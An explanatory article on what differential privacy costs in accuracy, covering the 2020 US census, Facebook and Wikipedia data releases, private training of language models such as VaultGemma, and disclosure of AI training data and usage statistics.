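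A few figures received no noise. The state populations are exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Each block's number of housing units is also exact, as is its number of occupied prisons, dormitories and similar facilities of each type. The number of people living in them is not exact.

The size of the noise depends on how the Bureau divided its privacy budget among the levels and tables. Under Abowd and colleagues' formula, a set of counts that received a tenth of the budget would have noise with a standard deviation of about 2 people, and a set that received a thousandth would have noise with a standard deviation of about 20. The Bureau reported a total budget of epsilon 19.61 with a delta of one in ten billion. Taken alone, an epsilon this large guarantees practically no privacy. Abowd and colleagues warn against judging the system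 by one such pair, because the same noise also satisfies smaller values of epsilon with larger values of delta.

The Census Bureau tuned the system on data from the 2010 census. The main target covered towns, reservations and similar areas with at least 500 people. In these areas, the published population share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. Twenty-five test runs confirmed that the system met this target. This is a sensible target for drawing voting districts, but meeting it is little evidence of accuracy on sparse data, because the target leaves out the smallest places and covers only the largest group in each of the others.

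### Did the noise or the adjustment cause the errors?

In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested an April 2021 trial version of the census data. They found that it systematically undercounted people in racially or politically mixed precincts, and thought it would probably make voting districts too unequal in population for the courts. The Census Bureau raised epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 before publishing the final data.

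*Census TopDown* (2022) used reconstructed 2010 data for Texas and found that mapmakers could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarized voting. Districts contain many census blocks, so much of the noise in the block counts cancels out.

Health researchers worried that the noise would distort rates of death and illness, which they calculate by dividing by the census population. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) recalculated county death rates with population figures from an early version of the system. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, and more in thinly populated counties. Krieger, Nethery and colleagues (2021) studied premature deaths in Massachusetts census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents, and found that the noise made little difference to the rates or to the inequalities between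 tracts. The two results are compatible because the same error changes a rate less when the population is larger.

Abowd and colleagues attribute the systematic errors entirely to the adjustment, because the noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count. Suppose, for example, that 20 members of a minority group live in one block of a town and none live in the other nine. The Bureau knows the town's total of 20 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each block's count. Without adjustment, the first block would show 20 people on average.

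The adjustment finds the closest set of non-negative counts that adds up to 20. As in the million-cell table, this leaves only positive errors in the empty blocks. Because the total is fixed, the extra people there come from the block where the group lives. On average, that block ends up with about 15 people, and the other 5 are counted in the empty blocks. The adjustment therefore makes concentrated groups look more spread out than they are.

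But the adjustment also cuts the total error across the ten blocks from about 40 people to about 10, on average.

In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) compared the real system's noisy counts with its final output and found a similar pattern. The unadjusted counts were too noisy to use without statistical modeling, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment reduced the errors to about the level of the method used in 2010. The remaining errors were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial relative to the population of small areas.

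The adjustment causes the bias, but blaming it for the loss of accuracy would be misleading. It is needed only because the noise produces impossible counts, and most small counts would be less accurate without it.

The developers had some control over which statistics the bias would affect most. In early versions, fitting thousands of mostly empty cells made even the population totals less accurate, although the Bureau had measured those totals precisely. Abowd and colleagues therefore had the algorithm fit the totals first and the details later, which protected the totals but distorted the details more.

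They also warn against using these tables to calculate household size in thinly populated areas. The system treats people and housing units separately, so the tables can show a block with occupied homes but no residents.

### Facebook's links

In 2020, Facebook gave approved researchers statistics on about 38 million web addresses that users had publicly shared more than about 100 times. The tables show how often people viewed, clicked and shared each link, by month, country, age group, gender and, for Americans, political leaning. The release contains more than 40 trillion numbers, according to Evans and King (2023), who developed methods for analyzing it in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*.

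Facebook added Gaussian noise to every cell, with a standard deviation of about 14 for shares, 40 for clicks and 2,200 for views. The privacy unit was a single action, such as one click, but Facebook chose the noise so that the guarantee would cover all the actions of 99% of users. If a link had 100 shares spread over 100 cells, the average count would be 1 per cell, and the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 14. Adding up the cells would give a total with a noise standard deviation of about 140, more than the true total of 100.

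Facebook did not remove negative values, so averages over many links remain correct. Regressions do not. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly a link's shares predict some outcome. The noise spreads out the share counts without changing the outcomes, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. The estimated slope shrinks by the factor

V / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true counts and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the true counts and the noise both have a standard deviation of 14, the slope comes out at half its real value. With several explanatory variables, the noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign.

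Evans and King correct for this with a method statisticians had already developed for other measurement errors. The noisy share counts in the example have a variance of 392. Facebook published the variance of its noise, 196, so the researcher can subtract it to recover the true variance, also 196. This is half the noisy variance, so the researcher doubles the slope. If Facebook had replaced negative values with zeros, the errors would have depended on the unknown true counts, and this subtraction would not work.

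The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. For a weak relationship, the researcher in this example would need twice as many links to match the precision of exact data. If the true counts varied by only 1.4, as they might in a sparse table, they would need about 100 times as many. That may be feasible with millions of links. But the correction only helps estimate patterns across many links, and it can't show how many people in one small group shared a particular link.

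King helped to set up the project that released the data, so he and Evans are not outside evaluators. In 2021 an outside researcher, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, found a much bigger error. He noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report, and the company admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Correcting for the noise could not have fixed this, because nobody outside Facebook knew that the data were missing.

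### Wikipedia's page views

The Wikimedia Foundation had long published how often people visited each page, and in 2023 it began publishing these counts by country. Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*. Most combinations of page and country have no visits on a given day, so the Foundation considers only pages that had at least 150 views worldwide, adds noise to the count for each country it covers, and deletes any result below a threshold. It leaves out countries where publishing might endanger journalists or internet users.

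The noise depends on how much one person can contribute. The Foundation does not track its readers, so for older data it could not tell which visits came from the same person. It chose to protect 30 page views a day, or 300 for the period before February 2017, when each preview of an edit also counted as a view. Since February 2023, the reader's own device has marked the first ten different pages it visits each day, and the Foundation counts only those. This limit allows far less noise:

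| Data from | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold | Larger cells dropped | False cells among those published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | about 424 | 3,500 | under 3% of those above 3,500 | under 20% |
| 2017–2023 | about 42 | 450 | under 3% of those above 450 | under 0.1% |
| since February 2023 | about 18 | 90 | under 0.1% of those above 150 | under 0.01% |

The noise figures follow from the published formulas, and the other figures come from Adeleye and colleagues. Only the Foundation has the exact counts, so outsiders can't measure the losses directly, but they can check whether the figures are plausible. With the current noise, a cell with 150 views has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below 90, in line with the reported rate of under 0.1%. An empty cell has about a 1 in 2.4 million chance of reaching 90.

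In the oldest data, an empty cell has about a 1 in 230,000 chance of being published. But there are a great many empty cells, and few real cells have more than 3,500 views from one country in a day, so up to a fifth of the published cells could be false. These data also lost up to 40% of the 1,000 largest cells.

The low drop rates for recent data cover only cells with more than 150 views, so many smaller cells could still be missing. Adeleye and colleagues do not report what share of all nonzero cells disappeared. By the same calculation, a cell with 50 views has about a 1 in 70 chance of being published, and a cell with 10 views has almost no chance. Readers of a minority-language Wikipedia in a small country may rarely appear in the published data.

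The Foundation accepted this loss because the people it consulted mainly wanted to know about popular pages and found tables full of small, unreliable counts hard to use. More than 95% of the published counts are within 50% of the true ones. The project also increased the number of country-level figures the Foundation published on a typical day from about 9,000 to about 360,000.

### Do such losses count against differential privacy?

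The debate over using differential privacy in public data releases has mostly been about the census, whose users were accustomed to detailed tables. In 2019, the historian Steven Ruggles, who runs a large census data archive at the University of Minnesota, and several colleagues argued that the method goes far beyond what the law requires. In their reading, the law forbids revealing who gave an answer but allows publishing statistics that someone might use to infer a person's characteristics.

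The Bureau had justified the change with an experiment in which its staff reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables and matched many of them to real people. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance, and compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They found in a simulation that chance could explain most of the matches.

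Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) add in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that a reconstructed record has no name attached. An attacker still has to link it to a person, so counting every correct record as a privacy breach exaggerates the danger. They argue that older methods can prevent reconstruction if agencies use them properly, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than the method of protection.

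The defenders have answered the objection about chance. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd and other researchers studied people whose race or ethnicity differs from that of most people in their block, because guessing the most common answer fails for them. For 3.4 million such people, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than statistical guessing. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) likewise found that their own attack did significantly better than guesses based on the general population. It could also indicate which reconstructed records were most likely to be real.

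These results show that exact or nearly exact tables for small areas leak information about the people who stand out in them. They do not establish how much harm results when someone learns a neighbor's race, or how much accuracy the public should give up to prevent it.

Abowd and colleagues also question the comparison itself. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected its tables by swapping some households' records between areas. This also distorted small counts, but the Bureau kept the details secret and never published a measure of the errors, so researchers usually treated the counts as exact. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish its method and the size of the noise, so users can account for the noise, as Evans and King do with Facebook's data.

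Kenny, McCartan and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate overall, which supports Abowd on this point. However, swapping in 2010 left the total population of every block unchanged, while the 2020 system did not. A village that needs its exact population therefore lost a count it used to have, though someone studying small racial groups there may have lost only the false impression that the old counts were exact.

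The losses are therefore a good reason to question whether a table should have so many small cells, but they give little reason to return to swapping. Publishing less geographic detail, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer advise, would reduce both the risk and the need for noise. But states need small areas to build districts of equal population, and the Bureau prepares the data before anyone knows where the district boundaries will be.

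### The ban in the United States

In June 2026 the US government ended the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy for new products. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistical product. The order's preferred alternative is "coarsening", which means rounding, using ranges or merging categories. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort.

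The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so it does not bring back the earlier method, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The published 2020 tables stay as they are. The Bureau presents the order as a response to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, but acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail for small areas and groups.

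Others expect a heavy loss. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicts that most mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the Commerce Department made the decision without inviting public comment.

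Coarsening data, by rounding counts or merging areas, loses information about small groups. If 20 blocks each have 4 residents from a minority group, rounding to the nearest ten gives 0 for every block, and the blocks add up to 0 instead of 80. Merging the blocks into one area keeps the total of 80 but hides which blocks the residents live in. Noisy counts would give a total that is right on average, provided the publisher kept the negative ones.

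The *Citizen Only Updated National Tally Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2025, would bar the Census Bureau from using differential privacy starting six months after enactment.

The courts have not ruled on whether differential privacy is lawful. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida sued over the 2020 census, claiming that differential privacy and a technique for filling in missing data had cost the state seats in Congress. The *Opinion & Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case in February because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and did not decide whether either technique had caused the alleged harm. The claim about differential privacy is hard to sustain because the Census Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine the seats.

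The plaintiffs filed a new complaint focused on the practice of filling in missing data. The court dismissed it in July for lack of standing, and the plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*.

A later administration could revoke the Commerce Department's order before the 2030 census. The U.S. Census Bureau plans to release trial data for public feedback in mid-2027, which should give users a first look at how much detail remains without added noise.

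## Does training a model with differential privacy lose rare data in the same way?

Language models occasionally reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so people can sometimes extract personal information from them. Developers can limit this by training the model with differential privacy. The added noise hides rare patterns more than common ones, as it does in a table. But a model can learn about a rare example from features it shares with common examples, which doesn't happen with a table cell. Training with differential privacy can also lose patterns that a noisy count would show clearly.

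### How DP-SGD works

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in many small steps. The standard way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows which way to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example.
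3. Clip each gradient: if its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters slightly in the resulting direction.

Clipping limits the sensitivity to C, the most that adding or removing one example can change the sum. The developer chooses the noise multiplier, σ, and calculates the total epsilon and delta over all the training steps. Using the finished model is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

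If *k* examples in a batch share a pattern that no other example has, together they can move the sum by at most *k*C in any direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC, regardless of *k*. As with counts in a table, a hundred such examples stand out clearly from the noise when σ = 1, but a single one does not.

Training repeats this many times, which seems at first to help. After T steps, a pattern with *k* examples in every batch has contributed up to T*k*C, while the noise has grown only to about σC√T because its errors partly cancel. Over 10,000 steps with σ = 1, a pattern that appears once in every hundred batches could match the noise.

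But every step also uses up part of the privacy guarantee, so the noise in each step must grow with √T, as it does when a publisher adds Gaussian noise to many counts. The total noise then grows as fast as the signal, so longer training alone does not make a rare pattern easier to learn.

### Five hundred handwritten eights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that this loss is uneven. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 6.23, it recognized 98% of twos but only 77% of eights. When the training data included only 50 eights, the network could not learn the digit at any epsilon below 10.

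A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Clipping alone reduced the accuracy on eights to 93%, as did noise alone. Most of the loss in accuracy came from using the two together. Late in training, the average gradient for the eights still had a length of about 110, compared with about 11 for the common digits. Clipping shrank both to 1, so the eights lost the larger gradients that could have made up for their small number. The noise then obscured much of what remained.

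In a table, a noisy count of the 500 eights at the same epsilon would typically be off by only about 0.2. But the network had 431,000 parameters, and DP-SGD added noise to each of them at every step. The noise in one step had a total length of about 525, about twice the maximum possible length of the sum of all 256 clipped gradients. Because this noise is spread over all directions, the combined gradient of many similar examples can still stand out, but learning to recognize a digit takes much more information than counting its examples.

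Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English when these made up less than 2% of the training data. They also trained a language model with an epsilon above 10 to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Its overall accuracy was about the same as without differential privacy, but it used a smaller vocabulary. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the smaller vocabulary hardly lowered overall accuracy.

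*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from more recent tests on other data. Under differential privacy, accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups but fell nearly to the level of random guessing for others, often underrepresented ones.

### Why a model may need to memorize rare cases

Part of this loss is unavoidable. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers data made up of many types, such as photos of birds from different species and angles. A dataset of n photos will contain only one example of some types. Memorizing that example's label will help with future photos if its type makes up about one in n of all photos, but is useless if the type will hardly ever occur again. One example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

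Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it correctly after training on that example but probably would not have without it. In one calculation, a dataset has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, a few of them common and most of them rare. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. The best possible algorithm has an error rate of about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

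Differential privacy restricts exactly this kind of memorization. Suppose nobody could predict an example's label from the rest of the data, and the likeliest label has probability p. Feldman proves that a private model can then predict the label correctly with a probability of at most

e^ε × p + δ

If the data contain ℓ examples of the type, all with the same label, the factor becomes e^(ℓε). With ten equally likely labels and a negligible delta, this gives the following limits:

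| Examples of the type | Epsilon = 0.1 | Epsilon = 0.5 | Epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 74% |
| 5 | 16% | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 74% | no limit | no limit |

This limit, like the one on publishing small cells, follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no algorithm can avoid it. But it affects only very small groups. At the epsilon of 6.23 in the MNIST experiment, it would not prevent a model from learning a label from a single example. The poor results with 500 eights therefore come from DP-SGD and the chosen network, and a better method might avoid them.

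The added error also depends on how much data each group has. In another of Feldman's examples, a population has 5,000 types, and the algorithm can memorize labels only half as well as it needs to. This limit adds 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000.

### Rare examples with common features

Feldman's limit applies only when a model cannot infer the answer from the other data, and often it can. A photo of a rare bird still shows a beak and feathers, which a model can learn about from thousands of other photos. In a table, the other cells do not make one cell's noisy count more accurate unless someone fits a model to the whole table.

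*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in small networks. Each artificial example combined a feature common to its whole class with a less regular pattern that the network had to memorize. At epsilon = 8, the private network was almost always right when the common feature was strong, but its accuracy fell sharply when that feature was weak. A network trained without privacy could still do well in that case by memorizing the patterns. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the non-private networks were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while the private networks were less accurate on the unusual ones.

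Zhang and colleagues also present a proof that error rates are higher for unusual examples. The proof compares upper limits on the two error rates, and a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher error, so their experiments are better evidence.

A group's size is therefore only one influence on how much accuracy it loses. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) identifies two others, the strength of the group's features and how severely clipping shrinks its gradients. These may explain why, in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on photos of plants and animals, the private model recognized reptiles well even though they were relatively rare in the training data.

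### Can developers compensate for the imbalance?

A developer training a model without differential privacy can show it rare examples more often or give them more weight. Doing this with DP-SGD would increase the influence of the people in those examples, so protecting them would require more noise.

Another remedy is to adjust the size of the training steps. Rare classes produce small average gradients, so the parameters that matter for them change slowly. Adam, a popular training method, compensates by dividing each parameter's change by the typical size of its recent gradients. But under differential privacy, the noise inflates this size for every parameter and hides the differences between them. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that removing the noise's contribution before dividing helps with rare classes. Evans and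 King used the same idea to correct regressions on Facebook's data. This correction doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the developer already knows how much the noise adds, but the noise in the gradients themselves remains.

*Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) replaces uniform clipping with a method that reduces each record's weight according to its risk. The method was not designed specifically for uneven classes, but imbalance harmed it far less than it harmed DP-SGD. It could help with tasks such as sorting reports of workplace injuries, which combine uneven classes with few examples. Part of its advantage may come from a weaker privacy guarantee, which applies only to one particular dataset, while DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any dataset.

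### A language model trained privately from the start

These experiments used small models. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained entirely with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open model of its kind at the time. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Epsilon is at most 2 and delta is about one in ten billion.

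This is a strong guarantee for one sequence, but a person's data may appear in many. The training mix includes some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies of a short document, epsilon could be as high as 14.

To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison had memorized some passages.

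The cost in accuracy was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and with an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |

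VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, which depends on specific facts. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy does not explain the whole gap.

Google planned VaultGemma's training using *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and worked out how best to use a given amount of computing power. The important quantity is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, because the noise does not grow with the number of examples in a batch. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614 and its batches contained about 518,000 sequences, so the ratio was about 0.0000012. In the MNIST experiment, the ratio was about 0.003, or 2,600 times higher.

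McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same computing power. Beyond a certain point, more computing power hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger epsilon. However, they measured the average error over all text, so we can conclude little about rare patterns from their results.

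VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences must share a pattern for it to match the noise. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences, and the model saw each of them about four times over 100,000 steps. One sequence could contribute at most about 4C in total, while the noise in any one direction added up to about 194C. A pattern would therefore need about 48 sequences, each contributing the maximum in exactly the same direction, just to match the noise. Real passages that mention the same fact differ in most other ways, so a fact that the model could not partly infer from other text would probably need many more.

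The definition of differential privacy is less restrictive. Even for a fact with 10,000 equally likely answers, Feldman's formula at epsilon = 2 rules out reliable learning only from four or fewer sequences, so training methods may have considerable room to improve.

### Do rarely stated facts suffer most?

A private model that has not learned a fact may still answer questions about it incorrectly. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how often this happens. They took GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose original training data contain nothing written after 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that were newer than its original data. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

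The model then had to write an article for each of these 355 titles. Another language model split its text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the article supported:

| Further training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Epsilon = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
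| Epsilon = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI, the private models showed little or none of the improvement that the non-private model gained from the new articles, although the difference at epsilon = 16 was not statistically significant. The loss was smaller on the science topics, probably because many of the concepts were already in GPT-J's training data. In a separate test, private training did not noticeably damage what the model had learned earlier without privacy.

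The automatic checker's ratings did not always match people's, so five computer science students also rated claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among the topics with better articles, the students found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims but 32% of those from the model with epsilon = 16.

VaultGemma also produced more false claims than the ordinary Gemma models. On the AI articles, 43% of its claims had support, compared with 49% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data but has about twice as many parameters. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data predates the articles.

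An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues sorts facts by how often they occur, which none of these comparisons does. They invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained a small GPT-2 model on them for 15 rounds. Some facts appeared once per round and others up to 60 times. Without differential privacy, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per round. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts.

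Training therefore loses rare facts first, but it can lose common ones too. A fact that appears 60 times per round is not rare in this experiment, since all the invented facts together make up only 580 statements. A noisy count of those 60 statements at epsilon = 13 would almost always be exact after rounding. The experiment probably overstates the problem for large models, because a small dataset gives DP-SGD much less signal relative to the noise. It also includes only five facts at each frequency.

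Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise shifts probability from true statements to false ones. They illustrate this with a toy model that only counts how often one word follows another. The model learned from 200 statements, each linking a person, a food and a place. They added Laplace noise to the count for every possible word pair and replaced negative values with zero. The more noise they added, the more false statements the model produced.

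Here too, noise creates false observations in empty cells. With 40 people and 25 foods there are 1,000 possible pairs, and at least 800 of them never occur in 200 statements. Each statement affects three counts, so the noise scale at epsilon = 1 is 3, and an empty cell gets 1.5 false observations on average. The empty cells therefore add at least 1,200 false observations to the 200 real ones.

DP-SGD does not add noise to word counts, so large models do not necessarily fail for the same reason. However, the private versions of GPT-J spread their predictions over more words than the non-private version. This is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

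### Are rare records in synthetic text also more exposed?

An organization can also use a private model to generate synthetic records, such as medical notes, and publish these instead of the originals. If the model has not learned the rare cases, the synthetic records will omit or distort them. Suleymanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which private synthetic data kept its overall accuracy but often made the results less fair to minority groups.

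Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether poorly represented records are well hidden. They used three methods, including DP-SGD, to generate synthetic text from clinical notes, posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. An attacker with access to the synthetic text then tried to tell whether a given record had been among the originals. The target records included unusual texts, records with rare labels and a random selection.

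An attack's score is the chance that it rates a record from the original data as more likely to have been in that data than a record that was not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best attacks on unusual records scored about 0.8 on three of the four datasets when the text came from a model trained without differential privacy. The average score fell to about 0.59 with DP-SGD, so differential privacy substantially protected unusual records.

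The amount of leakage that remained is less clear. Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of comparing a record with the synthetic text and reported the one that scored best. With about 50 members in each test, the best of 32 could score nearly 0.6 by luck. At epsilon = 0.5, one attack identified 16% of members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members. The guarantee allows at most about 14% in this test, so luck must explain at least part of the result, unless the generator failed to meet its guarantee.

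The same caution applies to their finding that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, compared with the 10% expected if all records leaked equally. They estimated each record's leakage from a few noisy tests and ignored negative estimates. With this method, measurement error alone would give the top tenth a share of about 40%, even if every record leaked equally little. It would also explain why the most exposed records changed from one release to the next and why none of the five characteristics they examined, such as length, was a useful predictor.

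Their best evidence that unusual records are more exposed comes from a test that mixed unusual and random posts about drug side effects and compared both with the same non-members. At epsilon = 4, the attack scored 0.127 higher on the unusual posts (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). But when limited to wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, it identified just 7% of the unusual posts and 3% of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

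A model trained with differential privacy can learn too little from an unusual record to describe similar cases correctly, yet still expose that record more than an ordinary one. Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on what an attacker can learn about each record, but ordinary records usually stay further below that limit because many others resemble them.

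## How are statistics about AI data released, and what does differential privacy cost there?

AI developers can publish statistics about their training data and about how people use their models. Laws in the EU and California require developers to disclose some information about training data, but only in broad terms, and neither requires added noise. Publishing statistics about use is voluntary, and a few companies protect them with differential privacy. The noise hardly affects counts of common topics, but much more is lost when a system also has to discover the topics and describe them in words.

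### What do developers have to disclose about training data?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider reports the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, by choosing one of three very broad ranges. It names the large public datasets it used, but it doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. It also lists the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can instead list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains.

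Providers can leave the other 90% of domains off the list. How much of the text those domains hold depends on how concentrated the data are. Suppose a provider scraped ten million domains, and the hundredth-largest has a hundredth as much text as the largest, the thousandth-largest a thousandth, and so on. The nine million unlisted domains would then hold about 14% of the text. A small company that listed only the 1,000 largest domains would leave out about 55%. The owner of an unlisted site can ask a provider whether it used the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

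California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems available to Californians, according to Tech Policy Press. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It must include their sources or owners and the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges", according to the statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists 12 required disclosures. The law has no cutoff like the EU's 10%, but its requirements apply to datasets, and a single dataset scraped from the web can contain millions of sites.

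Little information had come out by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for EU summaries and had found only five by 12 January, none from a major provider. The obligation to publish these summaries took effect in August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce the obligation until August 2026. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so more summaries may follow.

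No developer appears to have published statistics about a training corpus with differential privacy. For some statistics, the added noise would barely reduce accuracy. Suppose a developer publishes the number of documents in each language, counting at most 100 documents per author. At epsilon = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141 documents, which is negligible for a language with a million documents but larger than the count for a language with 100. The developer would also need to know which documents have the same author, which is often impossible on the web. Documents can also contain personal information about people who did not write them.

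Differential privacy would defeat much of the purpose of a list of sources. The Commission wants copyright holders to be able to find out whether a provider used their work. A personal website is a cell with one person in it, and the limit on partition selection means such a cell can appear with a probability of at most delta. A differentially private list would therefore leave out practically every site with a single author, however much text the developer took from it. The EU's cutoff also hides most small sites, but its purpose is to protect trade secrets and limit the burden on companies, and a large personal site can still make the list.

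### How Anthropic studies conversations with Claude

Statistics about use come from conversations that people expect to stay private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analyzes such conversations without anyone reading them. It works as follows:

1. Extract: a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private information.
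2. Cluster: the system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers together.
3. Drop small clusters: the system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Summarize: a second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
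5. Audit: a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. In a sample of a million conversations, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no cluster with private information. Their broad definition of private information covers facts that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15.

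Clio does not satisfy differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich textual descriptions, and relied on several layers of protection instead. None of these layers limits one person's influence as differential privacy requires. The minimum cluster size is exact, so removing one person from a cluster at the minimum makes the cluster disappear. A cluster's description can also contain details from a single conversation, depending on how well a model follows its instructions.

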